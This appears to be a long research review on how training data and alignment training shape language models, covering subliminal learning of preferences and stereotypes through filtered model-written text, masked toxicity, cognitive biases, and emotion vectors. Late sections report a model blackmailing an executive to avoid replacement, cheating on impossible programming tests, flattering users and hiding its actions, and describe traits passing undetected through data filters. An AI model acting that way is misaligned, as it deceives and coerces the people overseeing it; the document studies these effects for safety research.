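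Training on text that looks clean may not produce a clean model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through text that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers. The researchers then train a "student", a copy of the same original model that never sees the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

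The teacher's lists differ in only a few digits from those it would have written without the instruction to love cats. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's digits more probable. Because the student started out identical to the teacher, the same adjustment also tends to make it favour cats. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the student no longer picked up the preference if training skipped the few digits that the instruction had changed.

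This would be a serious problem for data filters if it were common. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and no filter could find a love of cats in a list of numbers. But Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is a by-product of one fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

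$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is one of the model's original tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$ are two much thinner tables that training fills in, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The rank $r$ is the width of the thin tables. A $W_0$ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 has only 64,000. People use LoRA because training so few numbers takes less memory and compute.

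Nief and colleagues found that the preference passed on best at a middling rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It faded at very low and very high ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the surrounding text. A Qwen student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf up to 50% of the time when that instruction was present, compared with 9% before training. Without the instruction, it named the wolf at most about 13% of the time. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

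That conclusion about LoRA has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When each rank had a suitable rate, the peak at middle ranks disappeared, and students with the lowest ranks picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

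Two other studies also found subliminal learning without LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (April 2026) gave the teacher its preference through steering instead of an instruction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) used a small base model with 160 million parameters.

Feng and colleagues think the preference spreads when it is the simplest way to fit the data. A student with few lists and many adjustable parameters can memorise the lists. If it has few parameters, or far too many lists to memorise, a single small change that accounts for all the lists is simpler, and preferring cats is such a change. As this explanation predicts, repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times spread the preference much less at the higher ranks than adding new lists did. If they are right, collecting more text of the same kind can make the problem worse.

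Neither side disputes that the effect depends heavily on circumstances. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so their percentages show what is possible rather than what is typical. The effect is also strongest when the teacher and student share an original model, so it is a problem with text written by models rather than by people. Results for a favourite animal may also not hold for a prejudice, which is much more complex.

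### Stories with the group taken out

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues tested whether social biases can pass through a filter in the same way. They instructed teacher models with weakened alignment training to hold a stereotype, for example that Muslims are dangerous. The teachers then wrote stories and computer code on unrelated subjects.

Two filters checked this text. One deleted every piece that named the group, and the other, a language model, deleted any piece in which it found an indirect reference. The filters discarded almost half of the 6,653 stories that one teacher, based on Mistral, wrote under the instruction about Muslims. The surviving texts include a function that turns lower-case letters into capitals and a love story about two teenagers with magic powers. The team also ran five of the filtered sets through two widely used safety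 classifiers, which flagged some stories for violence or sexual themes but no text for the stereotype in question.

The student models then trained on the filtered text and took the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test made of questions that the given information can't settle. A question might describe two people near the scene of a crime and ask which of them did it, and the right answer is "unknown". If a model answers $n$ such questions and picks the stereotyped person $s$ times and the other person $a$ times, its score is

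$$100\times\frac{s-a}{s+a}\times\frac{s+a}{n}=100\times\frac{s-a}{n}$$

The first fraction measures how one-sided the wrong answers are, and the second is the share of answers that are wrong. Multiplied together, they give the surplus of stereotyped answers per 100 questions. This table shows how far the score rose above that of the original model:

| Stereotype | Llama, stories | Mistral, stories | OLMo, stories | Llama, code | Mistral, code | OLMo, code |
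|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Poor people as lazy | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Black people as athletic, not intelligent | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Men as better leaders | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

These are the highest scores each student reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect. The published scores for Muslims are also whole multiples of 1/82, which suggests they come from only about 82 questions. Chance could easily produce a rise of 2.4 on so few questions, but not one of 46.3. The bias was also specific to Muslims. Three passes through the stories raised Llama's score for Muslims by 31.7, while its average score for other religious groups fell by 3.

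The students' longer answers also became more biased, as judged by a language model. The share of biased answers started at about 20% for each topic and rose by 26 percentage points for religion, 50 for race and 62 for poverty. When asked why some people stay poor all their lives, the original Llama listed poor schooling, low wages and discrimination, while the student trained on the filtered stories attributed it to bad decisions.

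The effect failed under several conditions:

- Mathematics carried almost nothing. The largest rise after training on worked solutions was 2.5 points, probably because a correct solution leaves the writer few choices.
- Teachers with their alignment training intact didn't pass on the stereotypes. Students that trained on their text became slightly less biased, by 3 to 8 points on average.
- Teachers from another model family had much less influence. Mistral's average rise was 19.3 points with its own family's stories and 6.6 with Llama's. OLMo's bias rose by 13.5 points with its own family's stories and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. Even so, Llama's stories raised Mistral's score for Muslims by 23 points.

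All the students were trained with LoRA. Going by Feng and colleagues' account, full fine-tuning on a few thousand stories might have passed on much less of the bias. It is also uncertain how clean the stories were. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the teacher's preference in supposedly filtered answers to ordinary requests. One of the two safety classifiers flagged 155 of the 3,700 stories that Llama wrote under the instruction about Muslims, but only 58 of those it wrote under the instruction about male leaders. The first set may have been a little more violent in general, though the other classifier found hardly any difference.

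Cho and colleagues favour the view that the stories taught the students a new prejudice rather than bringing back one that alignment training had suppressed, because only the targeted group's score rose much. But when they tried to instil the opposite beliefs, for instance that poor people are diligent, the share of biased answers rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points, compared with 26 to 62 for the familiar stereotypes. They accept that training most easily strengthens what pretraining already supports. This at least partly supports the idea that the stories brought back a suppressed prejudice, since a specific cue can bring back a specific stereotype. By the retraining test, the original models' neutral answers look like the result of suppression.

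A different kind of filter did catch some of this text. Cho and colleagues measured how much more probable each set of texts became when a model's instructions included the suspected stereotype, then compared that with the effect of 20 harmless sentences of the same form, on topics such as volcanoes. The check flagged 15 of 24 biased sets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six sets about Muslims but only one of six about male leaders. To use it, someone has to guess the stereotype in advance, and the model that scores the text has to be the one that wrote it. The check raised false alarms when the scoring model came from another family.

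### Which version of the slogan holds

Bad text makes a bad model when it is concentrated and comes late in training, especially when it consists of answers that the model learns to give as its own. The same text may do little harm when spread thinly through pretraining, and some of it can help. A developer with limited time should therefore check the fine-tuning data first. Wang and colleagues similarly advise prioritizing the data near the end of training.

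Filtering the training text can keep specialised knowledge out of a model, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with dangerous biology. But a model can learn biases from text in which every document passes inspection. The nurse sentences showed that this can happen without a hidden teacher. The experiments with model-written text showed that even word choices with no visible connection to a group can carry a bias about it.

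Knowing which model wrote a text, and under what instructions, can therefore matter more than reading it. But Feng and colleagues found that the same data can pass on a preference strongly under one training method and barely at all under another, so knowing a text's origin doesn't settle whether it is safe to use, and the developer still has to test the trained model.

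## What alignment training does to stereotypes and toxicity inside a model

When a trained model is biased, developers rarely retrain it from scratch on different text. They usually use alignment training, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for departing too far from its original behaviour. The reward and the penalty work against each other, and a short calculation shows the effect on a stereotype.

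### Why the objective leaves something behind

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The reward $r$ estimates how much people would like the answer. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that Resnik also used, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The starting model has usually had some fine-tuning on example answers, but the reasoning is the same for a base model.

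This objective has an exact ideal solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives a stereotyped answer to some question 20% of the time, and the reward for that answer is $3\beta$ lower than for any other. After ideal training, its probability is

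$$\frac{0.20\times e^{-3}}{0.20\times e^{-3}+0.80}\approx0.012$$

The stereotyped answer now appears about once in 81 attempts instead of once in five. It never disappears, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is above zero for any finite reward. An output filter, by contrast, multiplies the probability of a forbidden text by zero. Removing the last 1.2% would lower the training objective, because it would raise the average reward by about $0.037\beta$ but the penalty by about $0.049\beta$.

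This remnant may matter less than it seems, because $3\beta$ can be a very mild penalty. Rafailov and colleagues model the chance that a rater prefers the better of two answers as $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap in reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a gap of $3\beta$ means that raters prefer the unbiased answer only 57% of the time. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the gap is about $29\beta$, and the ideal solution makes the stereotyped answer rarer than one in a trillion. Real training stops well short of the ideal, but the objective can still make an answer very rare when raters clearly object to it.

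The more serious limit is that the reward must be lower for biased answers. If a stereotyped answer and a neutral one get the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both, and the stereotyped answer stays at 20%. Raters would probably mark down a statement that men make bad nurses, but few would notice a "she" in a rewritten memo. Training against such statements may also affect the model's choice of pronouns, because all of its answers depend on the same parameters, but the objective doesn't require it.

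*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of uneven coverage in seven recent models. The models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank prompts that linked a race with something negative, but 3.4% of those that linked one with something positive.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points out that the raters may also be biased. If raters' slight preference for the stereotyped answer raised its reward by $\beta$, its probability would rise from 20% to 40%.

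### From edited word vectors to GPT-2

Researchers were trying to remove stereotypes from language software before alignment training was common. They began with word vectors like those Caliskan and colleagues had measured. One method used the differences between the vectors for "he" and "she" and similar pairs to find a "gender direction", then removed that component from the vector of every supposedly neutral word. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Another method trained new vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could drop.

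Both methods succeeded by their own measure, but in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) could still recover most of the tested words' original gender leanings from the treated vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before treatment and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had a program sort their treated vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original leanings 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 treated words, and it correctly predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

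The stereotype remained in the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's bias but doesn't determine it, so setting the measurement to zero mostly hides the bias.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what preference training does inside GPT-2 medium, a small, old language model. They trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched the model for components whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these components made swear words and insults more probable. Subtracting just one of them from the model's activity cut the average toxicity score of its output from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts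 chosen to provoke abuse.

The team then trained the model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and its toxicity score fell to 0.208. Yet the toxic components, like every other part of the model, had barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's activity so that it triggered those components less. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic ability as bypassed rather than removed, and they confirmed this by restoring the original toxicity with a small change to the trained model.

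They suspect that the divergence penalty explains why the changes were small and widely spread. This is plausible, since the penalty rewards a model for otherwise behaving as it did before. But they didn't test this by repeating the training without the penalty.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the first account was incomplete. They studied four models with up to eight billion parameters. In each original model, they changed only the activity of the 256 most toxic components, setting it to its level after preference training. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons, the model's small individual units, had moved away from toxicity, and the others towards it.

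The toxic components survived training, but weakening them accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues say the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might expose them. Their experiments support the claim about masking better than the one about disturbances, because they didn't test whether disturbing arbitrary parts of the model brings the toxicity back.

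### Open and hidden stereotypes

Stereotypes are harder to follow through training than swear words. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured them in two ways. In the hidden test, a model saw ten names, five from each of two groups, and chose two to fill the blanks in a sentence. The sentence linked one name to a word such as "good" and the other to a word such as "bad". In the open test, the sentence named the groups themselves, and the model said how far it agreed. The tests covered six stereotypes about gender, race, age and disability.

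They then applied preference training to two small Llama 3.2 base models, with one and three billion parameters, using a public set of human judgements about harmless answers. They repeated both tests every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell towards zero, while implicit bias stayed within roughly the same range. The formula predicts this result if the reward covers openly prejudiced statements but not the choice of a name to fill a blank.

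Finished models had the same gap between open and hidden tests. GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with stereotypes about men's and women's occupations in 26% of open tests and reproduced them in 97% of hidden ones. For racial stereotypes, the figures were 1% and 37%.

The race scores on the hidden test, however, are no evidence of a racial stereotype, although Zhao and colleagues treat them as evidence of one. A model that always picked one name from each group and placed them at random would score 50%, and the six finished models scored between 27% and 46%. Their scores on gender and occupations were well above 50%, ranging from 73% to 100%. Alignment training is also not the only thing that lowers explicit bias, since a base model with 405 billion parameters scored just 3% in the open tests without alignment training.

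*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment training made Llama 3 70B less likely to agree with stereotypes but more likely to use them when pairing words. Some prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for instance, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Others asked it to pair the words itself. Alignment training cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would make about 50% stereotyped pairings.

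The words "black" and "white" can refer to race or to colour, and the team suspected that the aligned model was treating them as colours. Two further tests supported this. Adding a prefix that identified the words as colours hardly changed the result (93.6%), while replacing them with names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, lowered it to 38.5%.

The team then examined the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activity for "black" or "white" from the pairing task into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their "race-blind score" is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". The aligned model scored 0.188, while the base model scored −0.022, which favoured neither answer. With names, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context was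 clear.

Sun and colleagues propose that the guardrail comes into play only when the model represents race. If it takes the words for colours, nothing holds the association back. They tested this by making the 8B model more aware of race:

- They replaced its activity for "black" and "white" with activity recorded from the text "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The change worked best in the early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18.
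- They fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms. Stereotyped pairings fell to about 42%, and when the team confined the training to the early layers, agreement with open stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning the late layers or the whole model had a cost, since the model then failed to give a direct answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before.

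These interventions are good evidence that awareness of race affects the pairings, but they don't remove the stereotype. If the proposed explanation is right, they extend an existing guardrail to more situations.

The account has two weak points. First, the 61.1% shows that the aligned 8B model was openly biased too, so the team studied the mechanism in a model that lacked the outwardly unbiased behaviour they wanted to explain. Second, if a model takes "black" for a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may reveal little about what it has learned about Black people. The team counts an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, which makes more sense for judging the effect on readers than for judging what is inside the model. The same doubt applies to the lists on which GPT-4 wrote "black" and "white" beside good and bad words, though not to its choices between job candidates.

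Word choice probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues represented race with names, which are unlikely to be read as colours. When Sun and colleagues also used names, their aligned model scored 38.5%, within the 27% to 46% range that Zhao and colleagues found for race in finished models.

Another difference is that Zhao and colleagues tested six stereotypes, only one of them about race, and counted a response as stereotyped only if both blanks fitted the stereotype. They also gave very small models one round of preference training, while Meta had put Llama 3 70B through a full commercial process. The average across six stereotypes could therefore stay level even if one kind of racial association rose sharply.

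### Leanings that alignment training brings out

Pretraining clearly supplies the link between nurses and women, because word vectors contain it without any alignment training. The origin is less obvious for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. In one, the certainty effect, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Another, belief bias, is the habit of calling an argument valid because its conclusion is true.

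*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. It scores bias by how much more often a model makes a particular choice when a question contains an element that misleads people than when it doesn't. For the certainty effect, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned version scored 0.24, and a later version also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral went from 0.03 to 0.29. On one measure of belief bias, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the tuned models were more biased than the originals. The paper leaves open where these biases come from, although the increase looks like evidence that tuning creates them.

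Two years later, a team with the same lead author tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining or from the instructions used to finetune it (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*). They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instructions that had turned each into an assistant. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random settings, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. If the biases came from the instructions, models trained on the same set should have similar scores, whereas if they came from pretraining, models with the same base should.

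Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing instructions. The team measured how well each way of grouping the models fitted their scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instructions gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Even 0.104 is low, so the models that shared a base resembled one another only loosely. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It supports the claim that these leanings depend more on the base model than on the instructions, but it doesn't trace any of them to particular documents.

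The 2023 and 2025 results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The 2023 study compared models before and after tuning and found that tuning makes biases stronger, while the 2025 study compared tuned models with one another and found that which biases appear depends mostly on the base model. A base model can score close to zero on a bias test because it doesn't engage with the question. In one set of tests, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer the question, which can reveal its biases. Itzhak and colleagues call a bias "latent" before tuning and "observed" after it, but they inferred the latent bias from behaviour and didn't look for it inside the base models.

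Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked inside models and found that alignment training itself can be the main source of some biases. They studied seven ways to mislead a model that would otherwise answer a multiple-choice question correctly. One tested sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, by adding a remark such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Across all seven kinds of misleading prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the wrong one that the prompt favoured in 11 cases, while the aligned version did so in about 5,950. Three of the other four pairs of models showed a similar difference. In the exception, Qwen 2.5, the base model switched more often than the aligned one, possibly because its pretraining data included some text written by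 earlier aligned models.

Stereotyped pronouns and a habit of agreeing with the user therefore seem to come mainly from different stages of training. Predicting stereotyped pronouns lowers a model's loss in pretraining, and alignment training then has to work against that tendency. Raters may approve of answers that agree with the user, so the reward can strengthen a habit that was weak after pretraining. Cleaning the pretraining text would do little to reduce a bias that comes mostly from the reward.

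### What measurements inside a model can prove

Gupta and colleagues also took precautions that many similar studies lack. To test whether the base models already represented the tendency to give way without acting on it, they gave the base model the questions on which the aligned model had given way or held firm. They then trained a probe on the base model's internal activity to distinguish the two groups.

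A probe could succeed at this without detecting a hidden bias, for example because the first group of questions was harder. To check, the team ran it again on the same questions without the misleading cue. In four of the five base models, the cue improved the probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement was largest when the cue was a user's suggested answer, averaging 0.17.

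Even a well-controlled probe shows only that some information is present, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes too. In the aligned models, weakening the direction associated with giving way to the cue corrected 7% to 20% of the answers the cue had made wrong, while weakening a random direction corrected less than 5%. The direction does affect the answers, but most of the errors remained.

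Finding a concept inside a model is also different from finding a bias. A model needs some representation of insults to recognise them, and a representation of gender to understand the word "woman". Developers want to remove the link between a group and an unwarranted judgement, which is much harder to isolate than either concept alone. In ambiguous contexts, the aligned Llama models represented race less than the base models did. An auditor who took that as progress would have missed the rise in stereotyped pairings.

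The opposite mistake is to measure one direction, find nothing and conclude that the bias has gone, as with the edited word vectors. A single direction may not fully capture toxicity either. Yang and colleagues split toxicity into three directions in GPT-2 and found that the same component could increase it along one and reduce it along another. Sun and colleagues caution that such findings depend on the model, the method and the concepts researchers think to look for.

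Measurements inside a model can therefore disprove removal more easily than they can prove it. For stereotypes, the retraining test would be more convincing, but none of these teams ran it. The test needs a comparison model that never learned the stereotype, which someone would first have to pretrain on balanced text, as Trhlik and colleagues did on a very small scale.

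## Emotional patterns inherited from human text

Language models also pick up emotional habits from their training text. These habits can lead a chatbot to flatter a lonely user or to cheat when it keeps failing at a task, though they are not bias or toxicity in themselves. They are harder to remove by filtering the data than stereotypes are, because a model that didn't represent emotion would be bad at predicting what people write.

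### Why a text predictor represents emotion

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model predicts human text better if it represents the writer's emotional state. For example, if a customer's email to a shop begins "This is the third time I have written about my order," a demand for a refund is more likely to follow than a compliment, even though the customer has not named an emotion. Likewise, in fiction, a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. On this argument, representing emotion helps the model predict text, as does the link between "nurse" and "she".

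According to the Anthropic team, alignment training then teaches the model to write as one particular character, the assistant. Developers can't specify how that character should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, which may include how they react to failure or threats. Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

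If this is right, any filter that removed the pattern would also remove too much good text, as filtering out villains would, and the resulting model might not recognise a user in distress. A developer would do better to keep the representation and change how it affects the assistant's behaviour.

### Finding 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Anthropic models have since replaced. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about despair had to convey it through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue or circumstances.

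They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The vector for emotion $e$ is

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the average activity over all the stories about that emotion, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Subtracting the average over all emotions removes whatever the stories have in common. The team also removed the main directions in which activity varied during emotionally neutral dialogues, since these were unlikely to have anything to do with emotion.

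In large collections of other text, each vector responded most strongly to passages about the right emotion. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the procedure with plain word vectors, including GloVe, which give each word the same numbers in every context. He used 12 emotions and stories that a different model had written under the same ban. Averaging the vectors of a story's words picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The ban keeps out the word "desperate" but still allows the words that usually occur near it. For example, one of Claude's stories about desperation is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife.

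A second check is much harder to explain by vocabulary, and Barenholtz accepts that his criticism doesn't apply to it. A user writes cheerfully that some Tylenol, a common painkiller, has taken all the pain away, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version, which is safe, and 8,000 mg in the other, which can kill. When the model processes the one digit that differs, its early layers show no systematic difference in emotion. In later layers the "terrified" vector becomes more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model starts its answer. The user sounds equally happy in both versions, so the vector must reflect what the dose means and not the tone of the message.

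### What steering changed

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's preferences. They had it choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

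The team then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity steered with "blissful" over one that had been equally popular about 77% of the time, and one steered with "hostile" about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the earlier correlations. However, the steering was strong. The added vector was half as large as the model's typical activity at that point, ten times the relative strength the team used in its main blackmail test. The experiment shows that these vectors can shift preferences, but it provides little evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use.

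For the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. From a company's emails it learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released one recognises the test too often to blackmail anyone in it. A second test set programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one of them, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, but it could cheat by exploiting a regularity in the test lists. This table shows how often it misbehaved, with the added vector at 5% of typical activity:

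| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the addition task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the team went from steering the model strongly away from "desperate" to steering it strongly towards "desperate". The same change in steering for "calm" reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

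Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions in general were not the cause. Steering towards anger increased it at moderate strength, but at high strength the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the idea. With "loving" added, it encouraged the user to stop fearing the "gift". Steering towards calm therefore prevents blackmail but makes flattery more likely, so a developer can't rely on simply turning up one emotion.

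Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that these vectors represent emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation might instead represent an agent running out of options. She points out that steering towards "desperate" sometimes produced cheating in calm, methodical prose, whereas steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. If desperation were driving the cheating, she argues, the text should look desperate. This part of her case is not very strong, because the text often did look desperate in the blackmail test, and people can be desperate without showing it.

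Peiris's better evidence comes from the report Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent and vectors for negative emotions made them rarer, while desperation tended to rise before the model cheated on a task. An account based on emotion would have to explain each of these results separately, whereas they all fit an account in which the model continues with whatever usually follows from the situation it is in. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, because Anthropic's report examines those episodes only with other tools. If the vectors stayed flat, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the worst behaviour. Under either account, the model learned the pattern from human writing.

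### Characters, moments and feelings

The vectors respond in the same way to the emotions of the user, the assistant and people in stories. When Sofroniew and colleagues relabelled the speakers in their dialogues as "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors. A skeptic could therefore say the finding shows only that the model knows about fictional characters. The team replies that the assistant is itself a character the model writes, so whatever the model uses to work out how characters behave also affects what the assistant does. The steering results support this reply.

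The vectors also track only the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful. The team looked for a lasting mood by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, the probe identified the right emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little discernible emotion, so the team concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A model may still recover an earlier emotion from the preceding text when needed.

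None of this shows that Claude feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues repeatedly say. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise describes the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to the word "functional". It argues that emotions reorganise people's thinking by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and changing motivation, and that Claude's representations do none of this. That claim seems too sweeping, given how much steering changed what the model would do, although the researchers had added the emotion artificially in those tests.

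### From base model to assistant

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, such as questions about the model's own replacement, and measured the vectors just before each answer. The two versions' readings correlated at 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the difficult ones. The team says the base model's emotional structure was largely preserved. That is fair for the neutral questions, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

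Alignment training shifted the emotions in a consistent direction, raising "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" and lowering both "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model generated a flattered reply, while the finished assistant generated one stating that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable".

The comparison used one set of vectors for both versions, assuming that each vector meant the same thing in both. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) avoided that assumption by extracting vectors separately from six of Google's Gemma 2 models, a base and a tuned version at each of three sizes. In every model, the emotions differed most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.71 to 0.72 in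 the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the tuned ones. The base models already had this structure, so it must come from pretraining.

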